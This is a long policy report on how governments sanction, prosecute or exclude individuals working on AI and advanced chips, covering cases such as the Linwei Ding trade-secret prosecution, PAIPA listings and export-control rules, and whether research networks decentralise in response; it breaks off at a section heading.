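# Sanctions on individuals in restricted AI fields, and whether research networks adapt by decentralising

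## Why states target individuals, and the claim that networks adapt

Governments restrict some technologies partly by acting against the people who work on them. A finance ministry can freeze a researcher's bank accounts, a prosecutor can charge an engineer who took files from an employer, a border agency can refuse a visa, and a security service can forbid a specialist to leave the country. Governments used such measures against nuclear scientists and cryptographers long before they applied them to people who build AI.

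The case for targeting individuals assumes that work on a restricted technology will stop, or nearly stop, if a state removes the people leading it. The opposing view is that research communities adapt. On this view, the remaining researchers learn to manage without a central group, and the work continues under a leadership spread over more people and places.

### The measures and their targets

A targeted sanction is a penalty that a state or an international body places on named people or organisations instead of on a whole country. Listing, which means adding a name to the official sanctions list, is an administrative act that usually involves no trial. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the main lists. OFAC describes its sanctions as "either comprehensive or selective", and they work by blocking assets and restricting trade. Once OFAC blocks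 a person's assets, Americans may not handle that person's property or do business with them. Britain's sanctions against hackers are all selective. According to the UK government's *Cyber sanctions* guidance, they apply only to designated persons, who can be individuals or businesses. The government can impose financial and immigration restrictions on them and disqualify them as company directors.

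An export control, by contrast, requires a government licence before a technology, a product or the related knowledge goes to a foreign country or person. If an engineer in California explains controlled technology to a Chinese colleague in the same office, US law treats the conversation as an export to China, known as a deemed export. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls and keeps the Entity List, a register of foreign parties that may not receive US goods without a licence.

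Officials can aim such tools at a person, a company or a product, and each choice leaves something different unrestricted. In February 2026 OFAC listed Sergey Zelenyuk, a Russian dealer in software flaws that hackers can exploit, and his firm Operation Zero, according to HSToday's *Treasury Imposes Cyber Related Sanctions on Russian and UAE Individuals, Entities*. The sanctions still apply to him if he closes the firm. In March 2025 BIS added about 80 organisations to the Entity List, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, according to TechRepublic's *China’s AI Ambitions Curbed as US Cracks Down on Military-Linked Tech Firms*. The academy lost its unlicensed access to US goods, but its listing does not follow a scientist who moves to another employer. On October 20, 2026, the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove the products of DeepSeek,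 a Chinese AI developer. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) notes that the order extends to tools built on DeepSeek's open-source code. The order does not stop DeepSeek's engineers from developing the next version.

### Three kinds of restricted AI work

AI research depends on three things a government can try to withhold: compute, model weights and tacit knowledge. Compute is the processing power used to train or run a system. Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine a model's outputs; anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn through practice and personal contact and find hard to write down, such as a sense of why a large training run is going wrong. Customs officers can stop shipments of chips, but weights are files and easy to copy. Tacit knowledge spreads when people move or work side by side, which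 is the main reason to think that targeting individuals might achieve what restricting goods does not.

A restricted AI capability area is an area of AI work that the law limits because of its military use, strategic value or potential for serious harm. This definition covers three different situations.

In one, the technology is lawful and even prized at home, and the state controls trade in it. Advanced chips are the clearest case. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a BIS rule effective November 19, 2026. The rule requires a licence anywhere in the world for advanced chips going to data centres that supply more than a set amount of remote computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that remote access generally means renting the computing power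 of chips in somebody else's data centre, so no hardware or software reaches the customer. BIS had earlier advised that its rules did not cover this kind of service.

Controls on AI models are less settled. A January 2025 rule controlled closed weights if training had taken more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but exempted published weights, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. The Trump administration declined to enforce that rule, and the November 2026 rule removed the control on weights. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic replied that it could not block only foreigners at short notice, and switched the models off for everyone. Mondaq's *Commerce Department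 Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls a licence requirement this broad unprecedented and cites three BIS opinions, still on the agency's website, that do not treat remote access to software as an export. A customer has sued. Fable became available again on July 1 with added safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved US institutions, according to Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*, published later that month.

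The second situation concerns weapons. Ukraine has sanctioned Russian developers of AI for drones, including Neurolab, a centre that trains models for autonomous navigation and target recognition, according to UNN's *Sanctions imposed against Russian AI drone manufacturers and suppliers of relevant components*. The package also covers Chinese suppliers of engines, cameras and microchips. In November 2026, two more Ukrainian packages listed 81 Russians and 67 Russian companies, including makers of drones and ground robots, according to the President of Ukraine's *Україна застосувала санкції проти російських виробників дронів та роботизованих систем*.

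The third is the outright ban in domestic law. The European Union's AI Act, for example, forbids anyone to market or use AI for social scoring, or to build facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images. No one can get a licence to do these things, and the ban applies to Europeans and foreigners alike. The Act does, however, exempt systems developed solely for scientific research.

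These situations call for different tests of success. The US government wants to keep work on advanced chips out of Chinese hands, not end it, so a scientist who leaves a Chinese laboratory for an American one counts as a gain. Ukraine wants Russian work on drone AI to stop entirely. An outright ban fails if the forbidden use continues anywhere the law applies, no matter who leads it.

### What existing measures punish

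Neither the United States nor Britain runs a sanctions programme for AI. OFAC's *Sanctions Programs and Country Information* lists active programmes for countries from Afghanistan to Yemen and for themes as narrow as rough diamonds, but none for AI. Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office has thematic regimes for chemical weapons, cyber activity and unauthorised drilling, among others, but no AI regime.

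Legal 500's *Artificial Intelligence And OFAC Sanctions* (2026) explains that general US sanctions law still applies to AI, as it does to any other good or service. For example, Americans may not supply certain IT consultancy and design services to people in Russia, so a US company that built a customised AI application for a Russian enterprise could break the law, even though the prohibition was not written for AI. Selling through a reseller in a third country does not avoid the prohibition if someone in Russia ultimately benefits.

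A U.S. House bill, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), would have the State Department publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of individuals and entities, and would let the President block their assets. The bill targets unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another without the owner's permission. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on April 22, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In August, a group of senators introduced a measure against the same practice, described in *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026), from Senator Bill Hagerty's office. The House bill was still not law in mid-November, when Hansen (2026) urged Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

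In the American AI cases, sanctions on named people mostly punish theft and illicit transfer rather than research. The State Department first used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act in February 2026, against Zelenyuk, Operation Zero and an affiliated company. The act applies to those who knowingly took part in or benefited from significant theft of American trade secrets. In October the department used it again, against Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, the start-up of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets. Nobody in that case is accused of doing AI research as such. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that the sanctions also target the venture firm MiraclePlus for allegedly financing the start-up, which MiraclePlus denies.

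Company listings go further. BIS named the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence for developing large AI models and advanced chips in support of China's military modernisation. It objected to the development work because of whom it serves, not because of any theft. Ukraine's listings of drone developers have a similar basis, though they also cover firms that import components in breach of earlier sanctions.

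The House bill would also blur the line. It describes authorised model training as "a legitimate research method", but lets the model's owner decide what is authorised. Under its definition, anyone who queries a closed model to train another commits a "model extraction attack" if the terms of service specifically prohibit this. As drafted, that seems to include a university researcher in Shanghai who trains a small experimental model on a commercial system's answers. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, objects that such terms are private contracts that differ between companies and change often. It wants Congress to require both intentional account fraud and systematic extraction, which would exclude most academic work from the definition.

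### The case for targeting people

The argument that removing key people stops a field rarely appears in full. Laid out, it has four premises:

1. A few identifiable people hold the critical knowledge, connections or authority.
2. The measure really separates those people from the work.
3. Nobody can replace them soon.
4. The others take fright and do not reorganise to carry on without them.

All four have to hold. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the rest, the chance of all four would be about 41 per cent. (The real premises are not independent. Where very few people know how to do something, replacements are also likely to be scarce, so the first and third tend to stand or fall together.)

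Similar reasoning lies behind a proposal in *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). IAPS asks the US government to assess sanctions on the Chinese AI developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax "and their principals". It expects listing a company to work partly by making cloud providers and chip distributors see a risk in dealing with it. Deterring suppliers is a more modest aim than frightening researchers, and perhaps a more plausible one, since suppliers have other customers.

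The best evidence for targeting individuals is the case of Sugon, a Chinese server maker that the United States restricted in 2019 without targeting its leaders. They set up a new company, Nettrix, and continued the business with Sugon's technology and customers, according to TechRepublic, citing the *New York Times*. BIS did not list Nettrix until 2025. If leaders can continue a business through a new company, a government has reason to list the leaders. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, drew that conclusion in November 2026 when he asked partner states to list Russian drone makers along with their founders and directors.

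Sanctions listings alone do not separate people from their work. An asset freeze hurts someone who has assets, suppliers or customers within the freezing state's reach, and a researcher paid by a Chinese laboratory may have none of these in America. Chinese sanctions on Americans face the same limit. In December 2025 China sanctioned American companies and individuals over arms sales to Taiwan, and WilmerHale's *China Tightens Sanctions and Trade Restrictions Amid US-China Trade Ceasefire* (2026) judged the likely effect largely symbolic. Imprisonment does separate a researcher from a laboratory, but the state must first be able to arrest them. China's travel approvals for AI specialists serve the opposite purpose, keeping them in their work and away from foreign employers.

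A government may also want only to delay a programme. Hansen defends the House bill as a way to give the United States more time. Delay is easier to argue for than a full stop, because replacements can still come as long as they come late. A measure can therefore succeed without ending the programme. Anyone who cites a field's survival as proof that sanctions failed has to say how far the work would have got without them.

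### The counter-claim

Those who expect networks to adapt also make three linked claims. The first is that enough people outside the leadership already know how to do the work, or can learn it from published papers and code. The second is that these people can still get the money, materials and compute they need. The third is that when the leaders go, authority passes to several people or groups who can decide and act without a single centre. The strongest version adds that pressure on leaders causes this dispersal, and that the work survives because of it.

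AI offers some support for this view. Several leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that their developers publish the weights for others to run and modify. Alibaba's Qwen family alone underlies roughly 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*. If Alibaba lost its research leaders, thousands of outside developers could still adapt Qwen, but they could not easily train its successor. That takes people who have run large training jobs before and a great deal of compute, and the November 2026 chip rule affects the supply of compute. Evidence that outsiders can adapt an existing model therefore doesn't show that they can advance the field.

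A network can also survive for reasons other than decentralisation. A deputy may take over and run things much as before. A state may provide substantial funding and appoint a new director. The same team may move to another jurisdiction and keep its hierarchy. Or the community may never have had a centre, in which case it did not adapt. Nettrix is an example of relocation, since the company changed but, as far as the reporting shows, the same executives stayed in charge. To support the causal claim, a case would have to show that more people or groups held real decision-making power after the loss than before it, and that this helped the work continue at close to its earlier pace.

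## Asset freezes and prosecutions of named people

A research group has to adapt more when a member is imprisoned than when one is sanctioned, because a sanctioned researcher can still go to work. In 2026, American officials used both prosecution and sanctions over the same theft. A jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in January, and the State Department sanctioned his Shanghai start-up in October.

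### How a US listing works

Every US listing rests on a law or presidential order that defines which conduct qualifies. Most of the orders draw on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president restrict foreigners' property and transactions after declaring a national emergency. Executive Order 13694, for instance, deals with hacking and other cyber activity from abroad. According to HSToday, it covers misappropriating trade secrets or personal data for commercial gain, if this threatens US national security or the economy.

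Congress can also write the criteria itself, as it did in the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act (PAIPA), which became law in January 2023. A foreigner who stole American trade secrets or benefited from the theft can be listed under PAIPA only if the theft contributed materially to a significant threat to US national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability, or is reasonably likely to lead to one. The law also covers people who gave the theft significant support, and the chief executives and directors of the companies responsible. Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions* says such a law is attractive because lawsuits and criminal charges often fall short when the thief or the beneficiary is overseas, beyond the reach of American courts.

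Officials then assemble a file on the person, which can contain company records, press reports and classified intelligence. They need only have reason to believe that the person meets the criteria, and no judge approves the listing in advance. In a May 2026 Federal Register notice, OFAC (2026) gave "OFAC's determination" as the basis for adding new names. Targets usually learn of the case from the public announcement, because a warning would give them time to move their assets.

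The freeze takes effect at once and covers everything the person owns that is in the United States or held by an American. A bank with the person's account must refuse withdrawals and transfers and report the account to OFAC. The person still owns all of the frozen property but cannot use the money without a licence.

The freeze also extends to any company in which blocked people together own at least half, directly or indirectly. If one listed engineer owns 30 per cent of a start-up and another owns 25 per cent, Americans must treat the start-up as blocked, even though it is not listed. If a single listed engineer owns 49 per cent and runs the company, the rule does not apply, but OFAC can still list the company separately. Sometimes OFAC names a company that the rule already covers, which spares banks the work of tracing who owns it. The US Treasury Department announced that OFAC had listed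 Shanghai Heiying, a cybersecurity firm that had employed several known hackers, because its majority owner, Zhou Shuai, controlled it.

Banks check their customers and payments against OFAC's lists. OFAC can fine a company that broke the rules unknowingly, and a foreign bank that handles certain deals for a listed person risks being sanctioned itself, so many banks turn away business that the law would allow. Americans may not provide funds or services to a listed person or receive them from one, so an American laboratory could not pay a listed researcher or accept the researcher's unpaid help. A Chinese laboratory beyond the reach of these rules could continue to employ the same researcher.

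A listed person can petition OFAC for removal by arguing that the evidence was wrong or that circumstances have changed, or by offering a concession, such as resigning from a company or selling a stake. The Treasury says sanctions aim to change behaviour, not to punish. For a researcher listed over their research, the obvious concession would be to give it up. OFAC has no deadline for a decision, and judges reviewing a refusal mostly defer to the agency. Challenges occasionally succeed, as when a federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that OFAC had exceeded its powers by sanctioning the privacy software Tornado Cash.

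Others leave the list because policy changes. Legal 500's *September 2026 U.S. Sanctions Roundup* (2026) records selective removals that month from the Belarus, Russia and Congo programmes. The Ethiopia programme ended when the national emergency behind it expired.

### Why prosecution is harder

A prosecutor has to charge a specific crime, bring the accused to court, show the evidence to the defence and convince every juror beyond reasonable doubt. American courts generally do not begin a trial without the defendant, so charges against someone in Shanghai can remain pending for years without a trial. The charges still limit where that person can travel, since many countries extradite suspects to the United States.

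Foreign companies can be just as hard to convict. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* describes a prosecution that the Justice Department permanently dropped after 15 years. The government had won the arguments over jurisdiction and immunity but still had to prove what had happened across borders decades earlier. Sidley thinks criminal court is often the hardest place to deal with trade-secret theft by a foreign competitor. It mentions civil lawsuits and economic measures as alternatives.

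US authorities could put Ding on trial because they had arrested him in March 2024. Google had hired him in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to a personal cloud account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The files described Google's own AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

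The San Francisco trial lasted 11 days, according to the US Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. On January 29, 2026, after three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported.

Of the two offences, only economic espionage requires proof that the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors pointed to Ding's investor presentations, which stressed China's national policy on AI, and to his application to a Shanghai government talent programme, in which he promised to help China reach an international level of computing power. At a hearing, Judge Vince Chhabria called it a "real stretch" that a reasonable jury could have found the charge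 proven, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*.

On August 20 the judge acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction* (Miller, 2026) quotes him calling it "the rare criminal trial" in which the government won a conviction without enough evidence for one element of the crime. The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports that he found enough evidence for the theft counts, so those convictions stand. In other words, Ding had stolen the files for Chinese companies, but the government had not shown that he meant to help the Chinese state.

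Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors asked for 70 months and the defence for three months of home confinement. On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervision. Ding must also repay Google about $198,000 and pay a $2,500 fine. These figures come from Freedom Bunker's *US Blacklists Sam Altman’s Old Y Combinator China Pick* (2026), a repost of a ZeroHedge article. Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026) confirms a sentence of just under a year.

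The government is appealing against the decision to overturn the espionage convictions, the Associated Press reports. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* calls the standard for such an appeal demanding, although the appeals judges must read the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution.

The prosecution did little more than take a key person out of the field for a short time. Ding will be free to work on AI again when he has served his sentence, and his knowledge of Google's systems will be a few years older. His case also doesn't show how a field copes with such a loss, because Zhisuan was barely a year old when he was arrested.

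### The sanctions on Zhisuan and MiraclePlus

On October 19, 2026, seven weeks after the sentencing, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four organisations that it accuses of financing the company or having links to the financier. The four are the Beijing venture firm MiraclePlus, two of its funds, and a company that one of the funds owns outright. The State Department found that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from significant theft of trade secrets since January 5, 2023, when PAIPA became law. Ding's first uploads were too early to count, but the last of them and the December 2023 download came later. The department did not need to show any intent to help the Chinese government.

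MiraclePlus's founder, Lu Qi, was a senior executive at Microsoft and Baidu before joining the American start-up programme Y Combinator in 2018 to set up its Chinese branch. Y Combinator dropped the expansion a year later, and Lu's team carried on as MiraclePlus, according to The Straits Times. The State Department says that Ding applied to MiraclePlus's start-up programme and advertised his knowledge of Google's technology, and that the firm gave Zhisuan seed capital in return for a stake. The department treats that investment as significant support for the theft. EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) notes that this does not establish that MiraclePlus took any of Google's material.

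MiraclePlus denies that it ever invested in Zhisuan. It says the US government did not contact it beforehand and that it is now in talks to have the sanctions lifted. Ding did present his venture at a MiraclePlus conference, according to a court order cited by EconoTimes, but this does not show that MiraclePlus invested in it. Share records or bank transfers could probably settle the dispute. In a criminal trial, the prosecutor would have had to produce such evidence and let the defence challenge it before any penalty. Under PAIPA, the government imposed the sanctions first, and MiraclePlus must now persuade the same government to lift them.

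OFAC put the five organisations on its Non-SDN Menu-Based Sanctions List, which is separate from its main list of blocked persons. Officials choose from a menu of penalties for those on the list, including a full asset freeze. Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026) reproduces OFAC's entry for the first MiraclePlus fund. The entry blocks all the fund's property and prohibits all transactions with it except the import of goods. The sanctions also bar Americans from buying significant amounts of the five organisations' shares or debt. Reports disagreed about how severe the sanctions are, and China Money Network described the list as non-blocking.

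OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) announced general licences on the same day. One gives Americans until January 19, 2027 to wind down their dealings with MiraclePlus and its affiliates, but it does not cover Zhisuan.

All five targets are organisations. The State Department listed neither Ding nor Lu, even though PAIPA also covers chief executives and directors, so any American assets Lu owns are not frozen. A new fund under his management would be blocked automatically only if the sanctioned organisations owned at least half of it. Sugon's executives used the same gap when they moved their business to Nettrix.

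The freeze also does not extend far into MiraclePlus's investments. The firm usually pays $300,000 for a 7 per cent stake, according to Freedom Bunker, which is far below the 50 per cent threshold. Two of its better-known companies, the AI platform SiliconFlow and the robot maker AgiBot, are considering stock-market listings in Hong Kong. They can still deal with American banks and investors, who must avoid only MiraclePlus's own shares.

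Freedom Bunker expects the sanctions to be more symbolic than crippling, because a Beijing firm that invests in Chinese start-ups probably has little money in the American banking system. They may matter more to other investors. A Chinese venture firm with American partners now has a reason to ask founders where their expertise comes from, and to turn down those without a good answer. That could make it harder to build a company on stolen files, though no harder to do AI research.

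### Operation Zero and the threat over distillation

The first use of PAIPA, in February 2026, targeted a person, Sergey Zelenyuk. According to the US State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026), an Australian named Peter Williams stole eight hacking tools from his employer, an American defence contractor, between 2022 and 2025. He sold them to Zelenyuk's firm, Operation Zero, for millions of dollars in cryptocurrency. American prosecutors could reach Williams, who pleaded guilty in October 2025. Zelenyuk was in Russia, so the government sanctioned him instead.

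King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) describes how the State Department used PAIPA against Zelenyuk, Operation Zero and a company he controls in the United Arab Emirates. At the same time, OFAC listed all three under Executive Order 13694, along with four others: Zelenyuk's assistant, two men who had worked with Operation Zero, and Advance Security Solutions, a similar brokerage that one of those men had founded. Advance Security Solutions was already operating in the Emirates and Uzbekistan before the sanctions, so they cannot have caused the trade to spread to this second firm, and the trade could continue without Zelenyuk.

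Operation Zero's only reported link to AI is an effort to develop ways of extracting the personal data that people enter into language models and similar applications. The Treasury has since threatened AI developers more directly. On July 22, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned Chinese firms against covert, industrial-scale distillation of American models. He said that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" if such distillation amounts to theft of intellectual property (Güldoğan, 2026).

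Bessent's condition leaves a legal difficulty, because PAIPA punishes the theft of trade secrets, and an answer that a company sells to any paying customer is hard to call secret. Executive Order 13694, which has broader wording on the misappropriation of intellectual property, may fit better, especially if the firm had used fraudulent accounts. Bessent also spoke of firms, not researchers.

### Measures in China and Europe, and chip smuggling

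China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law provides a comparable instrument. WilmerHale likens the law's list to OFAC's main list and finds that China has used it cautiously, mostly against defence companies that sell no civilian goods in China and against human rights advocates. China added 113 parties in 2024 but only 39 in 2025, and it suspended measures against five after the American and Chinese leaders met in October 2025. The suspension suggests that governments can also trade away such listings in negotiations.

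In December 2025, China's foreign ministry sanctioned ten defence executives over arms sales to Taiwan, including Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, which makes autonomous drones and AI software for the military. The ministry froze any assets they had in China, banned Chinese organisations and individuals from doing business with them, and barred them from entering the country, including Hong Kong and Macau. Anduril sells to the United States and its allies, so it loses no customers in China. The accompanying sanctions on companies could still hurt if they cut off Chinese components or materials, but the travel ban on Luckey does not slow drone development.

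In July 2025 a court in Rotterdam sentenced a Russian engineer to three years in prison for breaking European sanctions by passing technical information about chip production to Russia. He had worked for ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips, and for the chipmaker NXP. The Dutch government had also banned him from the country for 20 years. Prison interrupts his work, but the ban could help Russia's chip industry, because an engineer who cannot return to a Dutch employer has fewer alternatives to a Russian one.

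American prosecutions over AI chips mostly concern trade, not research. Alan Hao Hsu, a businessman in Texas, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, and the court scheduled his sentencing for February 2026. According to the Justice Department, he and his company had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, which are used to train and run AI models. A conviction like this closes one supply route, but whether it slows a laboratory in China depends on how soon another trader takes over and at what price. The work requires a middleman's skills, which are much more common than experience of training large models.

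### Whether listings work

The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, an international group of researchers led by Thomas Biersteker and Sue Eckert, made the largest systematic attempt to measure the success of targeted sanctions. The group separated three aims. Coercion means getting the target to change its behaviour. Constraint means making the behaviour harder or more expensive, whether or not the target wants to stop. Signalling means showing the target and everyone else that the behaviour breaks a norm.

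The consortium divided United Nations sanctions since 1991 into 63 episodes, starting a new one when the sanctions or their purpose changed substantially. For each of three aims (coercing targets, constraining them and sending a signal), it judged how far the intended outcome had occurred and how much the sanctions had contributed. It counted sanctions as effective only if they did well on both. They were effective at coercion in about 10 per cent of episodes, at constraint in 28 per cent and at signalling in 27 per cent.

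The scores depend heavily on expert judgement. United Nations sanctions almost always accompany diplomacy, peacekeeping or other countries' sanctions, and nobody can observe what would have happened without them. The episodes also concern whole sanctions programmes, often including arms embargoes, against governments, rebel armies and terrorist groups, so they cannot be used to estimate the odds that a single engineer will stop working after an asset freeze. The distinction between the aims does carry over. A government that wants to slow a laboratory needs constraint, so its sanctions succeed if a researcher defies them but can no longer obtain chips.

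Another difficulty is that the most effective sanctions may never be imposed. Daniel Drezner, a political scientist, argued in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) that many targets give way at the threat stage. If so, studies of imposed sanctions include a disproportionate number of stubborn targets and understate the success rate. Bessent's warning about distillation could work this way. If a Chinese developer reduced its queries to American models in response, no sanctions list would show it.

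Evidence about listed people themselves comes from Bitcoin, where anyone can see payments to and from an address. Zola, Medina and Orduna (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Sanctions in the Crypto Ecosystem*, examined 43 people and companies whose Bitcoin addresses OFAC had published when listing them. More than half were listed for cyber activity, and others for drug trafficking or interference in American elections. No authority can freeze Bitcoin on the network itself, so a listing can work only by discouraging the owner and others who would deal with them. The researchers followed 387 listed addresses until February 11, 2024.

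After the listing, 21 of the 43 stopped receiving money at those addresses and 25 stopped sending it. Zola and colleagues conclude that sanctions were effective for about half. The amounts of money give a very different impression. Those listed for cyber activity had moved about $8.3 billion before the sanctions and moved about $3 million afterwards, less than a twentieth of one per cent. Among the drug traffickers, the sum fell from $120 million to $8 million. Those listed under the Russia programme had moved $39 million and afterwards moved $162. (The comparison flatters the sanctions, because the period before them was often much longer than the period after.)

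Both ways of counting can mislead. Anyone can send a few cents to a listed address without the owner's consent, so the owners of some of the 22 addresses that kept receiving money may have done nothing. The opposite error, assuming that an owner has given up because an address stops receiving money, is probably more serious. The study covers only addresses that OFAC published, and a listed person can open a new one in minutes and carry on there. The researchers propose grouping addresses by likely owner in future work to tell the two cases apart. Similarly, if a listed laboratory's name disappears from contracts and customs records, investigators still have to find out where its staff are working.

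## Exclusion by nationality: access rules, visas and deportation

Exclusion cuts people off from work, knowledge or territory because of their nationality or affiliation, with no finding that they did anything wrong. By contrast, a prosecutor has to prove a crime, and an official who lists someone has to claim that the person did something. Examples of exclusion include an employer keeping Chinese engineers away from a project and a consulate refusing visas to graduates of certain Chinese universities. Since officials need no case against any individual, they can exclude thousands of people at once. Most of those people would never have stolen anything, and they can usually work for somebody else.

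### How a laboratory can employ foreign nationals

Under the deemed-export rule, an American employer may need a licence to share technology with its own foreign staff. The rule covers source code and "technology", meaning information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled product. According to BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024), letting a foreign employee inspect a machine can be enough to release the technology. The employer needs a licence only if sending the same information to the employee's country would require one. An employer may therefore need a licence to show a document to a Chinese engineer but not to a British one.

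BIS determines a person's nationality by their most recent citizenship or permanent residency. Under BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, an Indian who becomes a British citizen counts as British, even if he keeps Indian citizenship. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons technology, are stricter. Under ITAR, sharing technical data with a foreign national counts as an export to every country where that person has ever held citizenship, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*.

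The deemed-export rule does not apply to green-card holders, refugees or people granted asylum. It also exempts published information and research intended for publication, so a Chinese doctoral student can usually join a university project on training methods without a licence, but may need one to see a company's unpublished chip designs.

BIS does not regulate hiring, so an American company may employ an engineer who used to work for an Indian organisation on the Entity List. But if the engineer is only on sabbatical from that organisation, the company needs a licence to share any technology covered by BIS's rules with them, including technology it could freely show to other Indians.

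Each licence application covers one person. The employer submits the person's passport, visa and a résumé listing education, jobs, publications and military service, and must explain any gaps in it. BIS's policy is to approve the application if it sees no unacceptable risk that the technology will reach unauthorised users and the employer accepts the conditions. The employer must report every year on the person's visa and job. If the person leaves, BIS also asks where they went, if the employer knows.

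The application must include a technology control plan, which sets out who may see which information and how the employer will keep others from seeing it. BIS looks for physical security, information security, staff screening, training, regular self-checks and a commitment from management. At a chip company, the plan might bar some engineers from one building and one set of files but let them work normally everywhere else.

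AI laboratories have a further difficulty, because a model can generate controlled information that no file contains. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends that laboratories record what employees ask internal models and what the models answer. It would match screening to access:

- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of the sanctions lists.
- Those who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities would also face questions about their foreign contacts.
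- The few who could copy a model's weights or switch off its safeguards would undergo something close to a security-clearance investigation.

Chinese nationals would still be hard to place in roles under this scheme. The licence exceptions for citizens of partner countries do not cover them, and the State Department's policy is to refuse them ITAR licences. Just Security concludes that a laboratory might have to exclude them from certain tests, such as attempts to make a model give weapons advice, but not from its models in general. California law also requires employers who hire outside investigators to tell the employee under investigation what the inquiry covers and offer them a copy of the report, which could warn a spy.

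BIS justifies this paperwork by arguing that people pass on design know-how most effectively when they work side by side. If that is right, excluding an engineer reduces what both the engineer and their American colleagues learn.

### Americans in Chinese chip plants

In October 2022 the US government applied the same reasoning to its own citizens and green-card holders. New rules required them to have a licence to support the production of advanced chips at plants in China, even if no American product was involved. The rules are better known for their controls on chip sales. According to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026), American companies have since then typically needed a licence to sell advanced computing chips to China.

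The restriction applied to plants making logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometres or below, or memory chips beyond set limits. "Support" meant supplying or servicing equipment and materials, or arranging for others to do so. BIS soon clarified that clerical work did not count. In October 2023 it exempted Americans working for companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries, so the restriction then mainly affected those employed by Chinese firms.

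The documented response to the rule was much smaller than the one described in a Twitter thread that the policy analyst Jordan Schneider translated from Chinese in October 2022. The thread claimed that every American executive and engineer in China's chip industry had resigned overnight. The *Wall Street Journal* counted at least 43 Americans in senior posts at 16 listed Chinese chip companies and described them as in limbo. The Dutch toolmaker ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. The *Financial Times* reported that Yangtze Memory Technologies had asked American employees in core technical jobs to leave. Yangtze Memory's American chief executive, Simon Yang, had stepped down before the rule appeared, so his departure is poor evidence of its effect.

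At least one prominent executive, Gerald Yin, changed citizenship. After a long career in Silicon Valley, Yin founded AMEC, a Chinese maker of chip-manufacturing equipment. AMEC's annual report for 2024 listed him as Chinese, while earlier reports had listed him as American, and he remained in charge of the company. This does not prove that he changed nationality because of the rule, but it shows a weakness in the rule, since an executive can keep the job by giving up American citizenship. There is no official count of how many others resigned or changed nationality.

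China continued to make advanced chips. In 2023 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a new Huawei phone and found a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. But SMIC had made simpler 7-nanometre chips before the rule, and it had a stock of foreign equipment. Washington restricted American labour and sales of chipmaking tools at the same time, so nobody can tell how much the loss of American staff slowed Chinese plants.

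### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

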